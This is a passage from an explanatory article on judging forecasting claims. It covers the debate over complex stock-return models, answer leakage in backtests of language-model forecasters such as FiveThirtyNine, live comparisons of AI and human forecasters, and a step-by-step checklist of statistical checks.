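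Kelly and Malamud reply that a combination of many small models is itself a complex model. They have a point, since 1,000 models with two random features each use 2,000 features in total. On this view, Buncic compared one kind of complex model with another. But the reply also changes the practical advice, because it means an investor can get the benefit by averaging small models instead of fitting one enormous model.

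### The authors' reply

Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They argue that they left out the intercept deliberately. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean lecture slides on the debate, they wanted to keep the model from simply learning the well-known momentum effect, and they note that versions with an intercept behave much like a momentum strategy. If so, adding an intercept and finding momentum, as Guo and colleagues did, is weak evidence about the original model. The centred version without an intercept, which performed poorly, is a better test of this defence because it also keeps the average out.

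They also object to Nagel's baseline, volatility-timed momentum, because he designed it after seeing the network's results and nobody had previously used it as a standard strategy. This is a fair complaint about the rule's high score, since matching a known result is easier than predicting one, but it doesn't affect Nagel's derivation or his artificial data. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by using the past average, which was a standard baseline long before the network existed.

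The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the network's behaviour economically. Kelly and Malamud think that strategies based on the volatility of the predictors describe it better than momentum does. One such strategy ignores past returns and holds more shares when the predictors are less volatile. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 over the whole period, compared with 0.38 for volatility-timed momentum. Its return beyond the market was significant overall but close to zero after 1975.

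On the theory, they distinguish *nominal complexity*, the number of features per training case, from *effective complexity*, which also accounts for how strongly the penalty restrains the weights. A model with 12,000 features and a huge penalty may be very simple in effect. Whether extra features help then depends on how strong the signal is and how it is distributed among the predictors. Nagel's calculation assumed the signal was spread evenly, so the two sides could settle part of this dispute by measuring how the signal in share returns is distributed.

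Some of the evidence for large models comes from other markets. In his slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly shows Sharpe ratios rising with the number of features for shares in several countries, bonds and futures, and advises forecasters to use the largest model they can compute. The slides also cover a model that chooses among thousands of individual American shares. Nagel is more sympathetic to that work when it uses 360 months of training data, because the many shares provide more information and performance improves with a longer window, as it should if the model is learning. He accepts that complex models can often beat simple ones, and disputes only that they can find much in twelve monthly market returns.

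### Exchange rates and the minimum penalty

In *Virtue or Mirage*, Kilic (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tried the method on eight currencies against the dollar. He used 12,000 features, the same penalty of 1,000 and the same three training windows, and left the features unstandardised to avoid the problem Fallahgoul had identified. He combined the forecasts from different random draws before scoring them.

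The method easily beat an ordinary linear regression, with a squared error up to 97% lower at the shortest window. But the regression was a poor baseline because its forecasts from twelve months of data were extremely erratic. A forecast that the exchange rate will not change is much harder to beat. With one set of economic predictors, the random features beat it significantly for only three currencies (the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen). With another set, they beat it only for the yen. Averaged over all eight currencies, the forecasts were worse than predicting no change at every penalty Kilic tried.

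The intercept mattered here too. With 120 months of training data, a trading strategy based on the forecasts had a Sharpe ratio close to 0.40 without an intercept, but its returns were no longer significant when one was added. Kilic concludes that the model had mostly picked up each currency's long-run drift. The forecasts for the three successful currencies held up at longer windows with or without an intercept, so there may be a real but narrow signal.

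He also used the original theory to estimate how strong the signal was. The estimate for the average feature was indistinguishable from zero, and the best penalty it implied was at least a trillion times larger than the one used for shares. A penalty that large would make the forecast practically zero.

*Is sophistication a panacea* (Laguerre, October 2026) works out when a random-feature model can beat a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, the model can't beat that forecast, however strong the signal is relative to the noise. Above it, the model can if the signal is strong enough, and a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. If the signal is spread perfectly evenly over all the patterns the features can represent, the model can never beat a forecast of zero, which supports Kelly and Malamud's view that the distribution of the signal matters.

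The relation between predictors and returns may also change after training. Laguerre shows that the model then needs a stronger signal to beat a forecast of zero. If the signal weakens between training and use, the resulting error grows with the number of features, which goes against the advice to use as many as possible.

His application to American shares partly supports the method. He estimated the signal in market returns, set the penalty high enough to guard against the signal weakening, and built portfolios that did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets against recent moves. That baseline follows from his comparison with a zero forecast, whereas Guo and colleagues test whether the model beats the average return of the past twelve months.

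## Language models that forecast world events

The stock-market network had only twelve months of training data. Developers train language models on a large share of all public text, but that text may already contain the outcomes the models are asked to forecast.

In a typical test, researchers ask a model for the probability of an event, such as a candidate winning an election or a company going public. The fairest method is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Most researchers therefore *backtest*, which means they ask about events that are already over and try to keep the model from using anything written after some past date.

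### A gap of about one question

On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot prompts GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to search for news, list reasons for and against, give a tentative probability, and then check and adjust it. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the bot on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and receive scores. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% ± 1.4, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

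On 177 questions, a gap of 0.7 percentage points is about 1.2 questions. If accuracy means the share of questions on which a forecaster favored the correct outcome, the crowd got 154 right. No whole number of correct answers gives the bot's 87.7%, since 155 is 87.6% and 156 is 88.1%. The bot's score may be an average over several runs or a different measure. One reader guessed that it was the average probability the bot gave to what happened.

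Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because it did about as well as the crowd, and crowds mostly forecast better than individuals. They did not base the claim on that gap. But showing that the bot and the crowd are about equal requires a test that could detect a sizeable shortfall, and 177 questions are few for that. Suppose the bot and the crowd favored opposite outcomes on twenty questions. The difference between their numbers of correct forecasts would then have a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 questions. The 95% margin would be about nine questions, or five percentage points, so the bot could really have been four points worse than the crowd.

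### Scoring a probability

Accuracy also ignores confidence, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit if the event happens. The *Brier score* takes confidence into account. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives a ceasefire an 80% chance and an interest-rate cut a 30% chance. The ceasefire happens, which scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the rate cut doesn't, which scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The average is 0.065. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

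If an event's true chance is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability. The term before it depends on the question, and an honest forecaster cannot avoid it without further information. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance.

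Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, and an average over mixed questions can rank forecasters misleadingly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses scores 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, gets a better score of about 0.099.

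### How the answer gets into a backtest

Phan and colleagues relied on two main safeguards. They assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they limited the bot's searches to articles published before a certain date. Critics attacked both within days, many of them in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong.

The first objection concerned the training data. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, pointed out that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson took over at the end of October 2023, and one of the Metaculus questions was about exactly that. Paleka and colleagues found a similar case. A version of GPT-4o gave no sign of knowing about events after October 2023 until they told it that its cutoff was November. It then gave the right date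 for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. (It might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October.)

Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that answers may be out of date, but they may later add small amounts of newer data, such as users' ratings of answers. A model's release date is a much safer limit on what it could have learned, though the instructions a company adds to its chatbot can mention later events.

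Date-limited search is worse, because it can return pages that were updated after the cutoff date. One of the announcement's examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. In the first search they tried, a critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to pages from before October 2023. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from 19 April 2024.

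Search rankings can leak information about later events even when nobody has edited the articles. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Similarly, an article that correctly predicted a war will probably attract more readers after the war starts and move up the rankings. A bot that reads the top results would then disproportionately see forecasts that came true.

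To deal with edited articles, Phan and colleagues' program checked the date tags on web pages and filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues object that some edited articles will get through, and that the filter can also make the bot look more accurate than it is. An article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome would have misled the bot in a real forecast, but if the article was later updated, the filter removes it.

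The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher put the question in a backtest in 2025. A yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a forecaster who knows the date of the test can tell that the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. Any set limited to questions with known outcomes, including the 177, can have this problem if some deadlines are later than the test.

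Some researchers write their questions from news reports after the events. Because news reports cover things that happened, these questions can be oddly specific, such as whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. On one set written this way, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right by using shortcuts in the questions.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that these flaws raised anyone's published score. The most direct evidence about FiveThirtyNine comes from Halawi, who ran its code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. That gap of 0.054 is about as large as the bot's lead over a forecaster who always says 50%. It is also too large to blame on a few unlucky questions, since even if the difference between the two scores had a standard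 deviation of 0.25 across questions, the standard error would be only 0.014. The retest doesn't show which leak was responsible, or whether the new questions just suited the bot less. One commenter wanted somebody else to repeat it before trusting it.

The organisation acknowledges that the bot does poorly on very recent events, that its probabilities are not always consistent, and that "superhuman" does not mean superhuman in every respect. As an example of the inconsistency, a user asked for the chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and got 35%, then asked about 2040 and got 30%, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. The listed limitations do not address the complaint about leakage. A member of the Metaculus team suggested settling it by entering the bot in the site's tournament on future questions, and offered to cover the cost of running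 it.

When two forecasters' scores are close, a few leaked answers can decide which one appears better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, describes a later system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on past questions, where lower is better. *Superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.111. The system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions, that would be enough to explain the lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 live questions, but said these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

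### Training a forecaster on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, made a more modest claim and built a better test. They took 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and divided them by date. The 9,800 training questions had outcomes between 1 July and 15 December 2024, and the 2,300 test questions between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025. They used two fairly small models with 14 billion adjustable numbers each, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and trained them as follows:

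1. For each training question, they collected news from the two weeks before the outcome and gave the model a summary of it.
2. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability. They ran it again, up to four more times, until it gave a different probability. This produced a pair of answers for 9,427 questions.
3. They ranked each pair by distance from the outcome. If the event didn't happen, an answer of 4% ranked above one of 8%.
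4. They adjusted the model's weights to make the better-ranked answers more likely, using a method called *direct preference optimisation*.

In the last step, training reduces

−log σ(0.1 × (a − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a is how much the log-probability of the better answer has risen since training began, and b is the same for the worse answer. No human wrote or graded any of the reasoning.

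As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same pairs of answers but ranked the answers in each pair at random. The table shows the average Brier scores on the 2,300 test questions, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Before training | Trained on random rankings | Trained on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 (0.214 to 0.229) | 0.214 (0.206 to 0.221) | 0.200 (0.191 to 0.209) |
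| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.212 (0.204 to 0.220) | 0.212 (0.204 to 0.220) | 0.197 (0.188 to 0.206) |

Training on real outcomes beat training on random ones by 0.014 for Phi-4 and 0.015 for DeepSeek-R1. Both differences have a p-value of 0.027 after correction for multiple comparisons. The much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196, which was not significantly different from either trained model's score.

The control rules out the possibility that the gain came entirely from exposure to months of news and thousands of examples of the models' own reasoning, which might have helped whatever the rankings were. This exposure may explain part of Phi-4's gain, since the random copy improved by 0.007, a third of the full gain. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 had more to learn from the articles because its original training data ended earlier. The rest of the gain must depend on the outcomes, unless it is due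 to luck. Turtel and colleagues report only one score for each version, so the seed variance is unknown.

Random labels remove all the information in the outcomes, as the section on grammar explained, including information that is easy to learn. For example, the model could have learned how often Polymarket questions end in "no". Turtel and colleagues do not report that share for the test set, but if 28% of the answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 28% every time would score 0.20, as good as the trained models. A control that shuffled the real outcomes between questions before ranking the answers would have preserved the proportion of "yes" and "no" answers.

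The model could also have learned to make more extreme forecasts, because the ranking ignores how far apart two forecasts are. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30% and the model gives one answer of 30% and another of 10%. The 10% answer ranks higher whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time, so on balance training favours it, even though its expected Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.21). The results show some sign of this. The trained DeepSeek model came within 22 percentage points of the outcome on 33% of questions, compared with 23% for the control, but it also missed by more than 71 points slightly more often (8.5% against 7.6%). The more extreme forecasts helped overall, presumably because the original models' forecasts were too close to 50%. A simple baseline could test this by moving all of the original model's forecasts away from 50% by a fixed rule.

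The control doesn't rule out leakage either. If some of the news summaries revealed the answer, training on real outcomes would teach the model to rely on them, while training on random outcomes would not, so the leak would widen the gap between the two. One of the paper's sample test questions is also puzzling. It asks whether Narendra Modi would win re-election in India, but he had already done so in June 2024, half a year before the test period.

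Later work removed the problem with the rankings. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score as the reward, so the expected reward was highest when the model gave its actual probability estimate.

### Many questions, one event

The 2,300 test questions were all resolved within a month of each other, and several could depend on the same event. One sample question asked whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would attend the presidential inauguration. Polymarket users often bet on many such guests at once, and cancelling the ceremony would have settled all of those bets together.

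This makes an unskilled forecaster more likely to look good. Suppose every question has a true chance of 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A rival says 70% each time, which scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, or 0.29 on average. The rival is worse, but its chance of winning depends on how the questions are linked:

| Questions | Chance that the worse forecaster wins |
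|---|---|
| 100, all decided by one election | 50% |
| 10 independent ones | 17% |
| 100 independent ones | 1.8% |

If the answers to a hundred questions all depend on the same event, the test amounts to a single bet. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system may therefore top a leaderboard because it bet heavily on one outcome, such as the winner of a presidential election, and was lucky. They recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event can decide all the results.

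Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's own forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Its forecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. If one national swing decided those races, most of the lead may come from one correct judgement. The scores also include Alaska as a Democratic win, although counting there was unfinished. A Republican win in that one race would have raised the forecasters' score by a quarter, to 0.108.

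Links between questions also affect Turtel and colleagues' p-values, which treat all 2,300 questions as independent. If the questions came in groups of five and the models' score differences had a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective sample size would be about 1,280 by the formula from the aftershock section. The uncorrected p-value for Phi-4 against its control would then rise from 0.018 to about 0.08. However, they compared the models as if each had answered different questions, and a paired test would probably have given a lower p-value. The evidence that outcomes helped is reasonable but not strong.

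### Live tests in 2026

The best AI systems now match teams of top human forecasters on questions about the next few months. The evidence comes from live tests, in which forecasts are due before anyone knows the answers, so the answers can't appear in training data or search results.

Metaculus has run the most direct comparison, a tournament in which the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters (the Pros) forecast the same questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them, and it combines each side's forecasts into one. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the Pros'.

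| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The Center for AI Safety announced its superhuman bot during the first of these seasons, when a team of ten good bots was clearly losing to the Pros. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 comparison covered 99 questions and had a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. For the summer season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly −7 to +6. The bots have clearly caught up since 2025, but these samples are too small to show which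 side is now slightly better.

The best individual humans still have a small lead over the best bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer season, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because it included the weaker ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other main live test, ForecastBench. Each two-week round has 250 questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and 250 that a program generates from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. This came about four months earlier than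 the institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

AI systems have overtaken the superforecasters on the generated questions, with 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table. These questions suit software that can look up a long data series and work out how often something has happened before. They also follow a few templates. In an earlier count by ForecastBench's developers, which Paleka and colleagues reprint, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts, so there are fewer independent cases than questions.

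On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters for the first time, but that lead is much less certain. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have been settled. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question. On this measure, Cassi's average was −0.022 and the superforecasters' was −0.017, with 95% intervals that overlap almost completely (−0.040 to −0.006 and −0.035 to −0.002).

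Both sides could also see a market price when they forecast, so that price is the obvious baseline. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each passes an uncorrected test, which is fair evidence because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

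Weaker models score much higher when they are shown the market price. On ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 points, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the figure comes from the institute's own analysis. The high correlation means that the model added little to the price, though it does not prove copying, because two good forecasters will often agree.

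Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The Fed holds eight regular meetings a year, so the test covered about as many decisions as the Twitter study covered days.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose system came third in the spring contest, and had argued a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range* makes a similar claim for a system from Turtel's company, based on its ForecastBench score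 in July.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. He considers ordinary forecasting questions largely solved and asks how well the skill carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example is how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to test live, because only one party will win and nobody can score the forecast for the other case.

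## Which check exposes which error, and how to run the checks on a new result

The table shows how six checks apply to the seven cases, including the two language-model forecasters. "Decisive" marks the check that did most to expose the error or, in the last row, to support the signal. "Helped" means the check gave weaker evidence. "Passes" means the misleading result passed the check or would have passed it. "Not run" means neither the researchers nor their critics reported such a check. A dash means the check does not apply to that case.

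| Case | More seeds | Untouched test data | Simple baseline | Control task | Reverse direction | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter mood and the Dow | not run | helped | decisive | not run | helped | missing |
| Aftershock network | passes | passes | decisive | passes | – | passes |
| Taiwanese trading network | decisive | helped | passes | not run | – | helped |
| Grammar probes | passes | passes | helped | decisive | – | passes |
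| Stock returns, 12,000 features | passes | passes | decisive | decisive | not run | passes |
| FiveThirtyNine bot | passes | decisive | passes | not run | – | helped |
| Forecaster trained on outcomes | not run | helped | not run | decisive | – | partial |

A check exposes an error only if it changes something the error depends on. New seeds change the starting weights, so they can expose a result like the trading network's, which depended heavily on those weights. They don't expose the stock-return network's error, because that network turned recent returns into much the same forecast in every random draw, and a thousand draws gave the same inflated score. New seeds don't remove a leak either, since every run of the FiveThirtyNine bot could read the same updated articles.

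Testing on untouched data exposes overfitting and, if the data are really new, leakage, but it doesn't show why a model scored well. The aftershock network, the probes and the stock-return network all did well on cases outside their training data, but people drew the wrong conclusions from those results.

Simple baselines were decisive in three cases and took almost no effort to run. But they do little to expose a lucky run, because a lucky run can beat the baseline too, as 29 of the 100 trading networks did against buy-and-hold. The errors a control task can expose depend on what it removes, which is why the aftershock network passed its control task.

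Most of the other checks depend on disclosure, though disclosure exposes no errors by itself. Promises to share data are a poor substitute. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request. In 1,669 cases, they did not share it.

### 1. Count the independent cases

Suppose an analyst reports that a neural network predicted correctly, in 28 of 40 months, whether a share index would rise or fall. The analyst had 120 months of data and kept the last 40 for testing. The inputs are five economic indicators, including consumer confidence. Coin tosses would do at least this well only 0.8% of the time.

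Counting the independent cases comes first because their number limits what every later check can show. Here there are at most 40, not 120, and there could be far fewer. If the forecasts and the market both kept the same direction for five months at a time, the test would amount to eight cases, and coin flips would score at least 70% about 14% of the time. Overlapping targets also reduce the count. If the network predicted the direction over the next twelve months, 120 rows would cover only about ten separate years.

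For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of rows. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) re-examines a model of civil war whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. The model's AUC was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four baselines it had supposedly beaten.

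To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy p from coin-tossing, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, a forecaster needs about

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

independent forecasts.

| True accuracy | Forecasts needed | Years of monthly test data |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 616 | 51 |
| 60% | 153 | 13 |
| 65% | 67 | 6 |
| 70% | 37 | 3 |

Forty months are enough to detect a real signal reliably only if the network is right about 70% of the time, which would be extraordinary for a share index. A network must get at least 26 of the 40 months right to pass. One with a true accuracy of 60% would pass 32% of the time, and one with 55% would pass 13%.

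### 2. Fix the model, inputs and score in advance

Each analysis setting left open gives a model another chance to score well by luck. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) demonstrated this with brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. Varoquaux swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have beaten 50%, and then tried almost fifty standard combinations of settings. Scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all twelve sessions, but one combination reached 71% with only four.

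If the analyst had tried ten independent set-ups, each no better than a coin toss, the chance that at least one got 28 months right would have been about 8%. The analyst can guard against this by writing down the choices before looking at the test months: one layer of four units, the same five inputs, a horizon of one month, and direction accuracy averaged over 30 seeds, compared with a forecast of "up" every month.

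A replication also needs a fixed definition of success. In one experiment on AI introspection, researchers alter a language model's activations to plant a concept, then ask the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* counts a success only if the model both detects the change and identifies the concept. It also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who found that large open models could detect that something was odd without identifying the concept. Whether the finding replicated therefore depends on whether detection alone counts as success.

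A reader judging a published result can ask how many set-ups the researchers tried. It is too late to settle the original study's choices in advance, but the reader can settle the choices for a rerun before starting it.

### 3. Split by time or by group

The analyst fits the network on months 1 to 60, chooses settings on months 61 to 80 and tests on months 81 to 120. Any average, scaling factor or value used to fill a gap must come from the first 80 months. If the cases come in groups, such as several scans of one patient, the analyst keeps each group on one side of the split.

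Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared complete code and data. Four had errors, all due to leakage, and these were the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused data filled in that way, and one had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 of AUC in the fourth. According to the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, nobody could have caught these errors just by reading the papers.

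The same project's leakage survey counted 329 affected studies in its 2022 version, 294 in the 2023 journal version, and 648 in the May 2024 update, which covers 30 fields instead of 17. The survey collects reviews that found errors, so these totals are lower bounds on the number of flawed studies, not estimates of how common leakage is. The rates within those reviews differ widely. One review of law papers found problems in 156 of 171, and one of medical papers found them in 3 of 15.

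The analyst might prefer cross-validation, which would give 120 test cases instead of 40. Apart from the problem of training on the future, this buys less precision than it seems to. Varoquaux combined simulations with results from real brain scans to estimate the error in a cross-validated accuracy:

| Cases | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±6 |
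| 1,000 | ±3 |

A score has a 5% chance of being too high by more than this margin and a 5% chance of being too low by more than it. The margin for 100 independent coin tosses would be only ±7, so cross-validation adds further error. Researchers often miss this added error because they calculate the margin from the spread between cross-validation rounds, as though the rounds were independent. In his simulations, this method made the margin at least 30% too narrow.

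Small samples also seem to have inflated published results. Varoquaux gathered 642 brain-imaging studies with a median of 89 cases and found that the larger studies tended to report lower accuracy. Selective publication would produce this pattern, though larger studies may also have had more varied patients, who are harder to classify. The figures date from 2017, but better networks do not change the coin-tossing limit on small samples.

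### 4. Fit simple baselines

The index rose in 22 of the 40 test months, so always predicting "up" is right 55% of the time. The announced network gets six more months right than this forecast, which needs no data. A single neuron with the same five inputs gets 23 months right. A good set of baselines also includes any rule the network might be imitating, such as "the same direction as the average of the past year".

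Showing that a network beats a baseline can take far more data than showing that it beats a coin flip. Suppose the network correctly disagrees with an "always up" forecast in 20% of months and wrongly disagrees in 15%, so it is 5 points more accurate overall. A paired test needs about 300 disagreements for 80% power. With disagreements in 35% of months, collecting that many takes about 860 months, or 72 years.

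### 5. Train many seeds and report all of them

The analyst now trains the network with 30 seeds. The runs average 24 correct months out of 40, or 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The announced run was the best of these, with 28 correct months, or 70%. That is about two standard deviations above the average, as the best of 30 runs usually is. The average run beats "always up" by 5 points, compared with 15 for the announced run.

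This lead has two sources of error:

- For the seeds, the standard error is 5/√30, or 0.9 points.
- For the test months, the analyst takes the share of runs that were right each month and subtracts 1 if "always up" was right or 0 if it was wrong. If these 40 monthly gaps have a standard deviation of 0.50, the standard error of their average is 0.50/√40, or 7.9 points.

Combining the two standard errors gives √(0.9² + 7.9²), or about 8.0 points, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from −11 to +21 points. This slightly overstates the uncertainty because the sum counts a small amount of noise twice. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the test months, and the interval should be wider if neighbouring months resemble each other.

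Nine of the 12 civil-war papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty.

### 6. Run the whole pipeline on shuffled and simulated data

A *permutation test* compares the real score with scores from data in which the inputs can no longer predict the outcomes. Shuffling single months would also destroy any tendency of rises and falls to come in runs, which can make the p-value too low. A *block permutation* keeps short runs intact:

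1. Cut the 120 outcomes into blocks of five months, leaving the inputs in place.
2. Shuffle the 16 blocks from the first 80 months among themselves, and do the same with the 8 blocks from the test period. "Always up" then still gets 22 test months right.
3. Repeat everything from scratch, including the choice of settings and all 30 seeds, and record the average lead over "always up".
4. Do this 199 times.

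If b of the N shuffled versions do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

Suppose 17 of the 199 shuffles reach a lead of 5 points. Then p = 18/200, or 0.09. The test is approximate because shuffling five-month blocks breaks up any longer pattern. Longer blocks would preserve more of these patterns but leave fewer blocks to shuffle.

The shuffled networks' average lead over "always up" is not zero. If they also predict a fall in 35% of months, but at random, they lose to "always up" by about 3.5 points, because rises are more common than falls. The p-value of 0.09 therefore measures the evidence that the indicators carry *any* information about direction. The interval from step 5 does not settle the harder question of whether the network is better than "always up".

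If the analyst insists on reporting the best of 30 seeds, each shuffled version must report its best of 30 too.

Varoquaux recommends permutation tests, but his literature searches in 2017 suggested that only about 15% of studies decoding brain scans used them, or 30% in one branch of that work. Permutation tests have become much easier to run since then. The test above needs about 6,000 training runs, plus those for choosing settings, but a network with four hidden units trains very quickly.

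Simulated data can also test whether the method detects a signal that is present. The analyst makes 100 artificial series in which the best possible forecast from the indicators is right 60% of the time, and runs the pipeline on each. If only 15 of them give a significant result, a non-significant result on the real data is very weak evidence that there is no such signal.

### 7. Reverse the direction where that makes sense

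If the analyst claims that consumer confidence *leads* share prices, they should also use the same network to predict from past returns whether confidence will rise or fall. If this reverse forecast beats its baseline by 8 points, the 5-point margin in the original forecast is no evidence that confidence comes first.

An investor who only wants a forecast can skip this step, because a predictor can be useful without being a cause. The step is also pointless when the order of events is already certain, as with an earthquake and its aftershocks.

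### 8. Test once on new data

The analyst has looked at months 81 to 120 too many times for them to be a clean test. The last step is to freeze the 30 networks and score them on months nobody has seen. At twelve forecasts a year, it takes almost thirteen years to collect the 153 needed to detect a true accuracy of 60%.

Adding indices from other countries would speed this up, but not by much, because markets move together. If the network's successes in the same month have a correlation of 0.5 between countries, twenty indices provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, which shortens the wait to just under seven years.

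Testing the result only once matters because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If the analyst tested it at five equally spaced dates and stopped as soon as it was significant, the false-alarm rate of an ordinary two-sided 5% test would rise to about 14%.

### Checking other people's results

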